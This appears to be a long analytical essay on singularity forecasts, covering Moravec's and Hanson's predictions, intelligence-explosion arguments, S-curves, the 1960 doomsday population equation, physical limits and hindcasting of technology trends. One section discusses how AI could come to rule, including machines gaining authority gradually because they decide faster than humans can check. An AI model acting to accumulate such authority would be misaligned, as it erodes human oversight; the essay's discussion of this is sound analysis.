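Growth in the speed of ordinary processors had already slowed by the time of the Scientific American article. Moravec had put the power available to individual AI programs at 500 MIPS in 1998, and the article gave 10,000 MIPS for a home computer. These figures imply a doubling time of about 2.3 years, compared with one year in the 1990s. He expected typical home computers to need another 20 or 30 years to match the brain, which moved the date to between 2028 and 2038. The forecast is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the brain estimate. If computers started from 500 MIPS in 1998 and doubled in power every year, they would reach 100 million MIPS around 2016. If they doubled every two years, they would reach it around 2033.

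The philosopher David Thorstad explains the slowdown in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Packing more transistors into the same area requires more power, and too much power overheats the chip. New chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad writes that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and that most of the rest think it already has.

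Predictions that chips would stop improving also have a poor record. Moravec recalls that in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip measured about three micrometers, experienced engineers published many articles warning that progress would soon end. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, at about a thirtieth of that size. Kaku expected silicon to fail by 2020 and cause chaos in the computer business, but manufacturers still make their most advanced chips from silicon. But Moravec expected components based on quantum interference to start taking over within about a decade, and they have not replaced the conventional transistor.

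### From hardware to capable machines

Moravec argued that faster computers had produced so little intelligence in the first decades of AI because AI researchers didn't have them. From 1960 to 1990, general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because research groups moved to cheaper machines as prices fell. After 1990, that power doubled every year, and programs for reading text, recognizing speech and driving soon improved. This is reasonable evidence that slow computers had held AI back, but it can't show that fast computers would be enough to produce intelligence.

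In 2008 he described four generations of general-purpose robots, each with computing power comparable to a particular animal's.

| Generation | Computing power | Comparable animal | What the robot could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, perhaps by 2010 | 20,000 MIPS | Lizard | Almost any simple chore someone has programmed |
| Second | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Learn from reward and punishment |
| Third | 5 million MIPS | Monkey | Rehearse actions in a simulated world |
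| Fourth, by 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Human | Reason abstractly and generalize |

The first generation of robots was late, but not for lack of hardware. According to the same Scientific American article, a few high-end desktop computers already reached 50,000 MIPS, more than twice what a lizardlike robot needed. Yet no robot in 2010 could do nearly all simple household chores. The second step of the argument failed, because the expected abilities did not follow from the computing power. Moravec had said he would be proved wrong in the long run if computers became powerful enough to match the whole brain but still lacked some human or animal skill, since the brain must then have an ability that computers lack. A delay of a few decades doesn't show that, but it does show that the date when hardware becomes powerful enough is a poor guide to when robots will be useful.

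Moravec was much better at predicting how people would build intelligent programs. In 1998 he wrote that large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would process huge sets of training examples under human supervision. Developers would then copy the results into vast numbers of smaller machines. AI companies now work in much this way, though their training computers are far more powerful than he suggested.

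Kaku's main objection to the robot forecasts was that computers lacked common sense, such as knowing that water is wet or that mothers are older than their children. The Independent article cites an estimate that a robot would need several hundred million common-sense statements before it could reason like a child, and claims that this problem had effectively stopped progress in AI for 20 years. One project, Cyc, spent more than two decades entering millions of these statements, mostly by hand.

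Language models, programs that learn to predict text from enormous collections of it, have greatly weakened this objection. Kaku correctly identified what was missing, but he assumed that people would have to supply it one statement at a time. Language models answer his examples easily without anyone having done so. They still make mistakes that a child would not, especially about physical situations that people rarely describe in writing.

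Rodney Brooks (2017) makes a similar objection that has held up better. He argues that when people see a machine perform one task, they credit it with the general competence of a person who can do that task. If a stranger says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee, anyone would assume that the stranger knows what shape a Frisbee is and whether a person can eat one. The image-labeling programs of 2017 could produce the caption but couldn't answer either question. Current AI systems can answer both, and they can also write and explain programs, which Brooks thought was far beyond machines at the time. His warning still applies despite the dated examples, because a model that passes a difficult exam may fail at parts of the job that the exam is supposed to represent.

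Brooks also objects to what he calls "exponentialism", assuming that exponential growth will continue. Such growth can stop because it reaches a physical limit or because customers no longer want more, and some trends were never exponential. Apple doubled the storage in a $400 iPod every year between 2003 and 2007, from 10 gigabytes to 160. Extending that trend gives about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPhone that year had 256. Once a pocket device could hold a person's whole music collection, few people would pay for more.

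Brooks's trend ended immediately after five data points that fitted an exponential curve perfectly, while Moore's lasted half a century after he extrapolated it from four. Nobody could have predicted from the fit which trend would last. It would have helped to ask who was paying for the growth and when they would have enough. Customers have kept finding uses for more computing power, which gives some support to Moravec's case.

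Brooks's third case is AI. He regarded the success of deep learning, the method behind language models, as an isolated event that took thirty years to achieve and that nobody had predicted. He argued that no law governs how often such events occur. Researchers have since measured several fairly steady trends in AI ability, so progress looks less isolated than it did in 2017, but nobody has found a physical process behind it comparable to shrinking transistors.

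### Hanson's emulated brains

The economist Robin Hanson proposed getting around the software problem by copying the brain's own software. An "em", short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain. Hanson's book *The Age of Em: Work, Love, and Life when Robots Rule the Earth* (2016) assumes that ems arrive and uses economics and other social sciences to work out what kind of society would follow.

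Hanson explains the method in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). Researchers would scan a human brain in enough detail to record the position and type of every part of every neuron, model how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run all the models together on a computer. If the scan and the models are accurate enough, the emulation should behave as the original brain would. Hanson expected fast enough computers and good enough scanners within a few decades but thought the models might take longer. Emulation would also need more powerful computers than Moravec's standard required, because it simulates the parts of neurons he had hoped to skip.

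The tiny worm *C. elegans* shows how hard the modeling may be. Its 302 neurons have about 7,000 connections, and biologists had known the complete wiring diagram for about thirty years when Brooks wrote. Yet a project to simulate the worm from the bottom up reported that it was not yet halfway there. In 2024 researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, but such a map shows where the connections are and omits much of what each cell does with its signals.

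Hanson expects a transformation soon because of the pattern he sees in human history. He divides it into eras of steady growth, separated by sudden changes to a much faster rate.

| Era | Doubling time | Doublings in the era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | 10 by 2008 |

The change to farming made growth about 250 times as fast, and the change to industry about 60 times. Hanson predicts in IEEE Spectrum that another change of the same size would make the world economy double in between a week and a month. (Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months.) The earlier eras lasted nine and seven doublings, which would make the next change overdue. Hanson also suggests an older era, in which animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans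 appeared. Based on that era, he would expect the next change by around 2075, although six more doublings of 15 years each, counted from 2008, would take until nearly 2100.

Two changes of growth rate are very little evidence. Even if the next change were a random draw from the same distribution as those two, the chance of its size falling between theirs, which is Hanson's range, would be only one in three. That assumption is generous, because he chose the eras after looking at the data, and what he measures changes from the number of hunter-gatherers to the output of the world economy. He concedes that it would be foolish to confidently expect all these patterns to continue, but thinks it would also be foolish to ignore them.

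Ten years earlier, Hanson (1998) had reached a different date by a different method. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* describes an economy that can grow very fast once the share of its capital used to make more capital approaches a limit. From past growth rates, he estimated that this share had risen from 13 percent of the limit in 1750 to 68 percent in 1995. If that trend continued, the share would come close to the limit around 2150. His historical comparisons therefore give dates ranging from "overdue" to the middle of the next century.

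The 1998 paper is more useful on causes. Most production needs many things, including land, energy, machines, trained people and legal permission. When one of them becomes much cheaper, the others limit the benefit. Computers, for example, were becoming cheaper far faster than anyone could train people who understood both computers and the businesses that used them. A single technology could therefore speed up the whole economy only if it improved almost every form of capital. By 2008 Hanson thought emulations might be such a technology, because they could replace workers, who receive about two-thirds of all income in rich countries. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost a few thousand.

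This argument applies to any machine that can do most mental work, however people build it. Hanson thought other approaches were unlikely to produce such a machine soon, and guessed that copying the brain had the best chance of succeeding within a century. Language models have since come closer to doing most mental work than any brain emulation has.

### Whether intelligence can explode

Machines that match human intelligence might improve only slowly afterwards. Good and Vinge instead described an intelligence explosion, in which such machines would soon far surpass people. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to become hundreds or thousands of times greater than ours.

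His first reason is that such an extraordinary claim needs unusually strong evidence. He also expects good ideas to become harder to find, as they have in chip design and in medicine. Drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Bottlenecks could slow progress too. If engineers make nine-tenths of a computation instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole runs only ten times faster. Chip factories and power plants also take time to build.

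Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than computing power. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs. In each case performance had improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

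The chess result depends partly on the scale. Elo ratings, which measure chess strength, are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Whether intelligence grows linearly or exponentially may depend entirely on how one measures it, which is a problem for both sides.

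Thorstad finds the best-known philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion too weak to overcome these doubts. David Chalmers argued that more intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was somewhat more gifted than the average person, designed a computer, which the average person did not do. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Nick Bostrom treated the growth of machine intelligence as design effort divided by difficulty, and gave reasons why the difficulty might stay low. Thorstad accepts that some of these factors could produce a burst of progress but sees no reason why it should last.

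The most important reply is that growth can accelerate even while ideas become harder to find. In the comments on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, one reader pointed out that the amount of research AI systems do could grow faster than the difficulty of improving them. Suppose that each doubling in the quality of AI software needs 41 percent more research than the last, but also doubles the amount of research that AI systems can do. Each doubling then takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. If each doubling instead needed four times as much research as the last, it would take twice as long, and progress would slow down. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before.

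So the dispute depends on a quantity that researchers can try to measure. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from the available evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). These estimates fall on both sides of the dividing line and are very uncertain, because the data on research effort and its results are poor. They make an explosion hard to rule out but don't show that one will happen.

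The calculation also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson defended roughly this assumption in an online discussion of their paper *Rebooting the singularity* (2025). A critic objected that copies of one system would share the same blind spots, whereas science depends on disagreement between people with different training. One of them replied with the example of a talented engineer called Ava, arguing that copies of her could retrain and develop their own ideas, while a company that kept hiring people would have to accept less and less able ones. The critic agreed for a few copies but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to become a "groupthink factory". AI researchers also need computers for their experiments, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a heated debate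 about whether a shortage of computing power would stop the process.

The disagreement is partly about how much growth would be enough to matter. One commenter on the digest thought a few days of explosive growth might be enough. Another answered that a brief acceleration could resemble population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI capabilities in important ways within a short time. Most of Thorstad's objections don't rule out this weaker version, since bottlenecks that would prevent a thousandfold increase might still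 allow a tenfold one.

### What ruling would take

If a computer matched one human brain and machine capacity then doubled every two years, it would take another 66 years to match the combined brainpower of all eight billion people. Companies could shorten this time by building many machines at once, but they would need factories, electricity and buyers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) says AI could greatly accelerate economic growth, and lists the power supply, the quality of the grid, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturization among the things that might slow it.

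Machines would also have to control physical equipment that people now operate and repair. Much of it is old and hard to change. Brooks found factories still running software from 1990, and one major manufacturer of factory control systems told him that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. In most factories, changing how the machines communicate took weeks of work by consultants and electricians, which could delay even an AI system that became brilliant overnight.

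To rule, robots would also need authority, the recognized right to own property, sign contracts and give orders. In his Scientific American article, Moravec expected robots to outperform people in every area and whole corporations to exist without human employees or investors. Yet he also expected people to have a "pivotal role" in writing the laws that govern those corporations, and otherwise to live like comfortable retirees. He doesn't explain why machines that are better than people at everything, including politics, would leave lawmaking to people, or why they would want to take it over. Computing power could make robots capable of ruling, but it doesn't determine whether they would want to rule or be loyal to people.

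Hanson thought war between humans and robots possible but unlikely. In IEEE Spectrum, he argued that people don't fear the left-handed will exterminate the right-handed because the two groups trade and live together, and that the same would apply to robots that were part of the economy. The comparison is weak, since left-handed people earn their living in the same ways as everyone else. In Hanson's scenario, human wages might fall too low to live on, and people would depend on income from land, businesses and investments. Their safety would then depend on whether machines, or the owners of machines, continued to respect their property.

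Machines could also gain power gradually, without seizing it. Hanson expected organizations to put fast machine minds in key positions of authority because slow human committees and regulators could not keep up. Even a machine no more intelligent than the people it replaces could gain authority this way if it decides faster than they can check and the organization loses money whenever it waits for them.

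## What mathematics and physics say about long extrapolations

The predictions of Moravec, Hanson and Kurzweil all require computing to keep growing for decades after their last data point. Growth in a finite world has to slow eventually, so their predicted dates depend on when it does. We can show with a few lines of algebra that early data contain almost no information about when growth will slow.

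### How a growth curve hides its ceiling

The usual formula for a logistic curve is X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t0))), where M is the ceiling, a sets the growth rate and t0 is the date when X reaches half the ceiling. If u stands for the exponential e^(a(t − t0)), the formula becomes X = Mu / (1 + u). Long before t0, u is tiny, so X is almost equal to Mu and appears to grow exponentially.

Dividing the logistic by this matching exponential gives 1 / (1 + u), so the logistic falls short of the exponential by the fraction u / (1 + u). This fraction equals X / M, the share of the ceiling that X has reached. The percentage growth rate drops by the same fraction. At 5 percent of the ceiling, growth that began at 40 percent a year has slowed only to 38 percent.

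| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall below the exponential | Growth still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 5% | 5% | 20-fold |
| 13% | 13% | 7.7-fold |
| 25% | 25% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 50% | 2-fold |

Ordinary measurement error can easily hide a gap of 5 percent. Forecasters also don't know the matching exponential, so they have to fit one to the same data, which makes the gap smaller. If someone has eleven perfect readings, one per doubling, with the last at 5 percent of the ceiling, the best-fitting exponential is within about 2.3 percent of every reading.

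The height of the ceiling is just as hard to see. If two quantities began on the same exponential, and one has a ceiling 20 times its present level and the other a ceiling about 200 times its present level, they now differ by less than 5 percent. The first will reach half its ceiling after a little over four more of its original doubling times, and by then it will be at half the level the exponential predicts.

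### One S-curve or a chain of them

Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that information technology was approaching the "knee of the curve", which he defines in the first chapter as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it becomes explosive. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis asked how much growth could remain after such a point if the curve is logistic rather than exponential.

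Modis put the knee between about 10 and 13 percent of the ceiling. At 13 percent, the exponential is 15 percent higher than the logistic, a gap he thought most people would notice. The table lists the same gap as a 13 percent shortfall because it measures against the exponential. Below 10 percent, he argued, a growth process can't seriously affect society, just as a seedling at less than a tenth of its final height is still vulnerable to rabbits. Growth from the knee to the ceiling is then a factor of 7 to 10, or up to 14 in his historical cases, which he considered too little to be alarming.

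His lower limit is unjustified. Whether a rabbit can eat a tree depends on the tree's height in meters, and a giant sequoia at a tenth of its final height is about eight meters tall. A technology could likewise transform society at a thousandth of its ceiling.

Modis was also wrong about chips, expecting transistor counts to rise at most eightfold from their level at the time. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012 had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max of 2023, which combines a processor and graphics circuits on one chip, has 92 billion, about 30 times as many. Doubling every two years would have given about 45 times as many, so the exponential was much closer than his forecast.

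Modis had a better point about statistics. Kurzweil had concluded that American economic output grew exponentially because the correlation was close to 1. But a curve that bends gently also correlates almost perfectly with an exponential, so a high correlation doesn't establish that growth was exponential. Modis used a stricter measure of fit and found that a logistic matched the data three times better. The logistic still gave a bad forecast. Modis predicted that growth would slow progressively from 2013, but the American economy grew faster in the following ten years than in the previous ten, which included a financial crisis.

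Kurzweil answered the general objection years before Modis's chapter appeared. In *One Half of an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil (2001) agreed that each technology follows an S-curve but argued that each successor starts a new one. He used this to explain the continued growth across the five computing technologies on his chart. He expected flat integrated circuits to reach their limits in 10 to 15 years and three-dimensional computing to follow. Memory makers now stack hundreds of layers of storage cells, but most processors still have a single layer of transistors.

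A chain of S-curves can add up to an exponential. If each technology improves computing power a thousandfold in 20 years and the next one is ready on time, computing power doubles about every two years. If one successor arrives ten years late, the doubling time over those 30 years rises to about three years. If each successor also brings a smaller improvement than the last, overall growth slows and is no longer exponential.

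Modis had studied chains of S-curves and argued that the chain as a whole follows a larger S-curve. Chemists, for instance, discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries. In Modis's model, the waves get shorter as the larger curve nears its ceiling. If new products replace old ones three times as often as before, he would infer that the underlying technology is about 87 percent exhausted. Kurzweil, by contrast, treats ever faster changes of technology as evidence of acceleration.

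In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis concedes that his argument may look too simple because of these chains, but adds that slow periods separate their links. American oil production is an example. Modis fitted an S-curve to cumulative production since 1859 and found that an exponential fitted about as well until 1951. Yearly production peaked in 1970 and then mostly declined for almost four decades. Fracking then opened up new deposits, and by 2018 yearly production had passed the old record. A forecast of uninterrupted growth made in 1970 would have been wrong for decades, while one based on the S-curve in 2008 would have been wrong within a few years.

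### The knee and the moving singularity

A more basic problem with the knee is that exponential curves don't have one, as the blogger amitp pointed out in *singularity is near* (2005). Multiplying an exponential by a constant has the same effect as moving it sideways, so changing the vertical scale moves the apparent bend. On a chart just tall enough for the latest value, the curve is always at an eighth of the full height three doublings before the right-hand edge. If the doubling time is two years, the curve seems to take off around 1999 on a chart ending in 2005, and around 2019 on a chart ending in 2025. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps upward mean multiplying by equal factors, the curve is a straight line.

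The writer Kevin Kelly made a related criticism of Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his site The Technium. The chart plots major events in biological and technological history on two logarithmic axes, one of which counts years before the present. Kelly objected that any such chart will put the singularity at time zero, or "just about now".

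Suppose, for example, that the gap after each event is half the time from that event to the present. An event 1,000 years ago is followed by events 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and the events pile up without limit today. Someone who had drawn the chart by the same rule a century ago would have seen them pile up then, because the pile-up always falls on the date from which the chart measures time.

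Selective memory could also produce the pattern. Modis, who collected the milestones for another of the book's main charts, suggested that people remember recent events better and forget most of the distant ones. He grouped 302 milestones from 15 lists into 28 clusters. He acknowledged that one list had come without dates, which he added himself, and that another consisted of his own guesses. He fitted an exponential to the amount of change per milestone, which gave new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and infinite change by about 2023. A logistic fit put the next milestone in 2033. Change did not become infinite, though people could argue about whether recent AI counts as a milestone.

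In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere. He also called it "utterly invalid" to extend a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis, as the blogger Kevin Drum had done with one of Kurzweil's charts. He accepted extending a straight line only if the time axis is linear, the other axis is logarithmic, and technologies exist to support the growth. On that kind of chart, the gap between events keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

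Kurzweil defended the knee as the point at which growth begins to matter. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 computers, only a few thousand scientists cared. Later growth from 10 million to 80 million had the same shape on a chart but changed the world. This definition is sensible, but locating the knee this way requires evidence about how computers affect society at different scales, which a growth curve doesn't contain.

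Kurzweil explained that he used "singularity" to mean something like the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can hardly see. Density at an event horizon is finite, so the objection that computing can't become infinite doesn't apply. But without an infinity, nothing on the curve marks the date of the singularity, because a smooth exponential has no special point. Kurzweil's date has to rest on his estimates of the hardware and software needed to reproduce the brain.

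### When population was due to become infinite

In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disagreed in the comments, pointing out that world population growth had risen from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1 and finally 1 percent. He didn't expect growth rates to rise forever, but he thought most people would call it a singularity if they rose much further.

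The best-known attempt to extend this pattern is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. The three engineers supposed that because people communicate, a larger human population can cooperate better and grow faster. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the population N, which gives dN/dt = cN^2. Then 1/N falls by the same amount, c, every year, so it reaches zero on a definite date, at which N is infinite.

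They fitted a slightly more flexible version to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The typical error was about 7 percent, and the fitted date was uncertain by 5.5 years either way. The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, close to von Foerster's birthday on the 13th.

Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date of infinite population to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They themselves had to extrapolate "only 4 percent" beyond their last observation. That figure is correct in calendar years, but the extrapolation was far larger in doublings. According to their equation, population doubled fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958. It would then have had to double more than six times by the start of 2026, and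 infinitely many times in the months between then and the predicted date.

| Start of year | Equation, billions | United Nations estimate for that year, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

Sources disagree about when the forecast failed, depending on whether they look at growth rates or totals. Slate Star Codex says that population left the curve in 1961, but the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still ahead of schedule in 1994. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, growth peaked at about 2.3 percent a year in 1963 and then declined. The equation's growth rate was only 1.5 percent in 1960, but it kept rising and passed the actual rate in the 1970s. By then the actual population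 was ahead of the forecast, and it stayed ahead until the mid-1990s. Anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the forecast was doing well for thirty years after the growth rate started to fall.

The authors had argued that technology would keep feeding everyone, and broadly it did. But as child mortality fell, contraception spread, and more women studied and took paid work, couples chose to have fewer children than they could have fed. The IBTimes UK article puts the birth rate at less than half its 1960 level and cites a United Nations projection that population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

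The curve would have failed anyway, because from 2023 onward it requires the population to grow by more than about 25 percent a year. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so growth could not exceed that rate even if every one of them had a baby every year.

The authors wanted to prevent the outcome they forecast. They wrote that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as before, and they called for halving the birth rate so that the average family had just over two children. Birth rates have since fallen by roughly that much, mostly without the central control they had in mind. They deserve some credit for the warning, but they greatly overstated how likely the curve was to continue.

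The date passed quietly. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), citing ABC News, reported that the economist Javier Birchenall thought the paper had been a provocative warning, and that the demographer Peter McDonald said fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead. Two weeks earlier, Newsbomb's *Ο κόσμος θα τελειώσει σε δύο εβδομάδες, Παρασκευή και 13* (2026) had quoted the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who judged that von Foerster had been right about the past and wrong about the future.

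Slate Star Codex suggests that the same change ended hyperbolic growth in the world economy. For most of history, more people made more discoveries, which in turn made it possible to feed more people. Tractors and other machines later replaced human labor, but they couldn't invent anything, so the feedback weakened once families shrank. If AI systems could do research, money would once again buy researchers, and growth could start to accelerate again until something else limited it. The essay calls this very speculative, but it does give a reason to watch whether AI can restore the feedback between wealth and discovery, which we can't tell from the old growth curve.

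### Ultimate limits

Physics sets limits that no change in behavior can remove. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd considered the best possible computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system can switch between distinguishable states, and the limit rises with the system's energy. Lloyd assumed that the computer could use all the energy in its mass, or 9 × 10^16 joules by E = mc^2. It could then carry out about 5 × 10^50 operations per second on about 10^31 bits, and would be about as hot as a nuclear explosion.

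Computers at the time performed about 10^10 operations per second. Lloyd estimated that Moore's law would close the gap in about 250 years, around 2250, if it continued, though he did not predict that it would last that long. The gap amounts to 135 doublings, which would take 203 years at 18 months each and 271 years at two years each, so his date is about right.

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman concluded that no civilization can ever process more than about 10^120 bits, and that Moore's law can't last more than 600 years. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, distant galaxies will pass out of reach, so a civilization can gather only a finite amount of energy. Processing information also takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on temperature, and an accelerating universe never cools to absolute zero. Reaching 10^120 bits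 from a single bit takes 399 doublings, or 598 years at 18 months each. Computers already process far more than one bit, so less time is left. Krauss and Starkman assumed that the acceleration never fades.

The speed of light restricts growth even without a fixed ceiling. Machines that spread out from Earth at light speed for t years would fill a sphere whose volume is proportional to t^3. If a cubic meter can hold only so much computing power, total capacity can't grow faster than t^3 in the long run. After 1,000 years, the volume would take another 260 years to double. But this limit matters only after people have packed the space near Earth with the densest possible computers, because until then they can add capacity without spreading farther out.

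Melvin Vopson applied similar reasoning to data in *The information catastrophe* (2020). He assumed that people produce 10^21 bits a year and that this amount grows by 20 percent annually.

| What the data would reach | Vopson's estimate | Redone with his assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Power use equal to humanity's today | About 300 years | 257 years |
| One bit for every atom on Earth | About 350 years | 356 years |
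| Half the mass of the Earth | About 500 years | 508 years |

Vopson's power estimate is wrong because he gave humanity's power use as 18.5 × 10^15 watts, which is a thousand times too high. His starting amount of data is also too low. The circulating estimate for 2024 is 147 zettabytes, or about 1.2 × 10^24 bits. Starting from that figure would bring every date about 39 years closer.

Such corrections matter less than the growth rate. If data grew by 5 percent a year, people would need about 1,300 years to produce a bit for every atom on Earth, and if it grew by 50 percent, about 160. Vopson also assumed that nobody ever deletes anything and that each bit takes only the theoretical minimum of energy. His figure for mass depends on his own conjecture that stored information has mass, which no experiment has confirmed. The calculation shows that data can't grow by 20 percent a year for centuries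 on one planet. People would stop paying for storage long before they ran out of atoms, so the calculation doesn't forecast a catastrophe.

### Limits that matter sooner

Lloyd's limit is almost irrelevant to the next few decades. The computers of 2000 had reached about one part in 10^40 of it. Under the logistic formula, growth toward that limit would therefore have been slower than exponential by one part in 10^40 at that point, and nobody could detect the slowdown for about two centuries. The limit is compatible with both steady growth until 2100 and a complete halt next year.

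Kurzweil relied on the first half of this. The economist John Quiggin noted in *Singularity review repost* (2012) that Kurzweil conceded computing has limits but denied that they would constrain it before the Singularity. Kurzweil was right about the ultimate limits, but practical ones can take effect much sooner, as they did for processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second. John Mashey, commenting on the same post, recalled that Intel's chips had reached about 3 billion cycles per second by 2002. Doubling every two years would have brought them to almost 100 billion by 2012, but they were still near 3 billion because of heat and delays in the wiring. Today's fastest desktop chips reach about 6 billion. Transistor counts kept rising throughout, so an extrapolation could succeed for one measure of the same chips and fail for another.

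Demand can also set a limit. Quiggin explained that if a 1 percent fall in the price of computing leads people to buy more than 1 percent more of it, computing takes up a growing share of the economy and could eventually speed up the growth of the whole economy. If they buy less than 1 percent more, its share shrinks, and computers end up doing much the same jobs almost for free. Another commenter pointed out that the value of American computers at current prices rose by just 3 percent between 2001 and 2011, while the quantity more than doubled in official statistics, which adjust for improvements in quality.

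Some questions are also too hard for any amount of computing to answer by brute force. One example is finding the only combination of on-off switches that opens a lock. Each added switch doubles the number of combinations, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more switch in the same time. If it tests one combination per operation, Lloyd's ultimate computer could search a panel of 193 switches in a year. All the computing that Krauss and Starkman allow a civilization, until the end of time, would be enough for 398 switches. A quantum computer could roughly double these numbers. To go much further, someone would have to find a pattern in the lock that makes trying every combination unnecessary.

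## Statistical tests of how far a technology trend can be extended

Researchers can't tell from early data when growth will level off, but a trend may still last long enough to be useful. They can test whether it does by hindcasting. They hide the later part of a record, forecast it from the earlier part, and compare the forecast with the hidden data. For example, a researcher might use memory-chip prices from 1975 to 1980 to forecast the 1990 price, then compare it with the actual price. Repeating this for many technologies and starting years gives thousands of test forecasts without waiting years for results. It also identifies curves that fit the past well but forecast badly, as Modis's logistic curve for the American economy did.

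### Two rules that nearly tie

In 2013, Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Quan Bui and Jessika Trancik used hindcasting to compare six forecasting rules on the costs of 62 technologies. The two best rules were a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, "but Moore's law is not far behind".

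The rules nearly tied because production of most of these technologies also grew roughly exponentially. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by 20 percent every three years, and both rules give the same forecast. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one rule missed, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

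If production stopped growing, Moore's law would still predict improvement at the same rate, while Wright's law would predict a slowdown. Hindcasts can't show which law is right if production grew throughout the period they cover. The good record of forecasts based on dates may therefore depend on production continuing to grow, which isn't guaranteed over many decades.

Nagy and colleagues also measured how errors grow with the forecast horizon, the time between the last data point and the date being forecast. They defined the error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost, and found that its square root grew steadily, typically by 2.5 percent for each year of the horizon. Doubling the horizon therefore makes the logarithmic error about four times as large.

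### A random walk with a steady trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a model that treats each technology's cost as a random walk with a steady trend. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from the resulting cost. Nagy and colleagues had fitted trend lines to similar data and treated departures from them as temporary. If a shortage had just doubled the price of solar panels, a trend-line forecast would predict a return to the line, while a random-walk forecast would start from the higher price. The random-walk model was more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

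Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, plastics and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each possible starting year, they estimated the trend from only the five yearly changes before it and forecast every later year in the record. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

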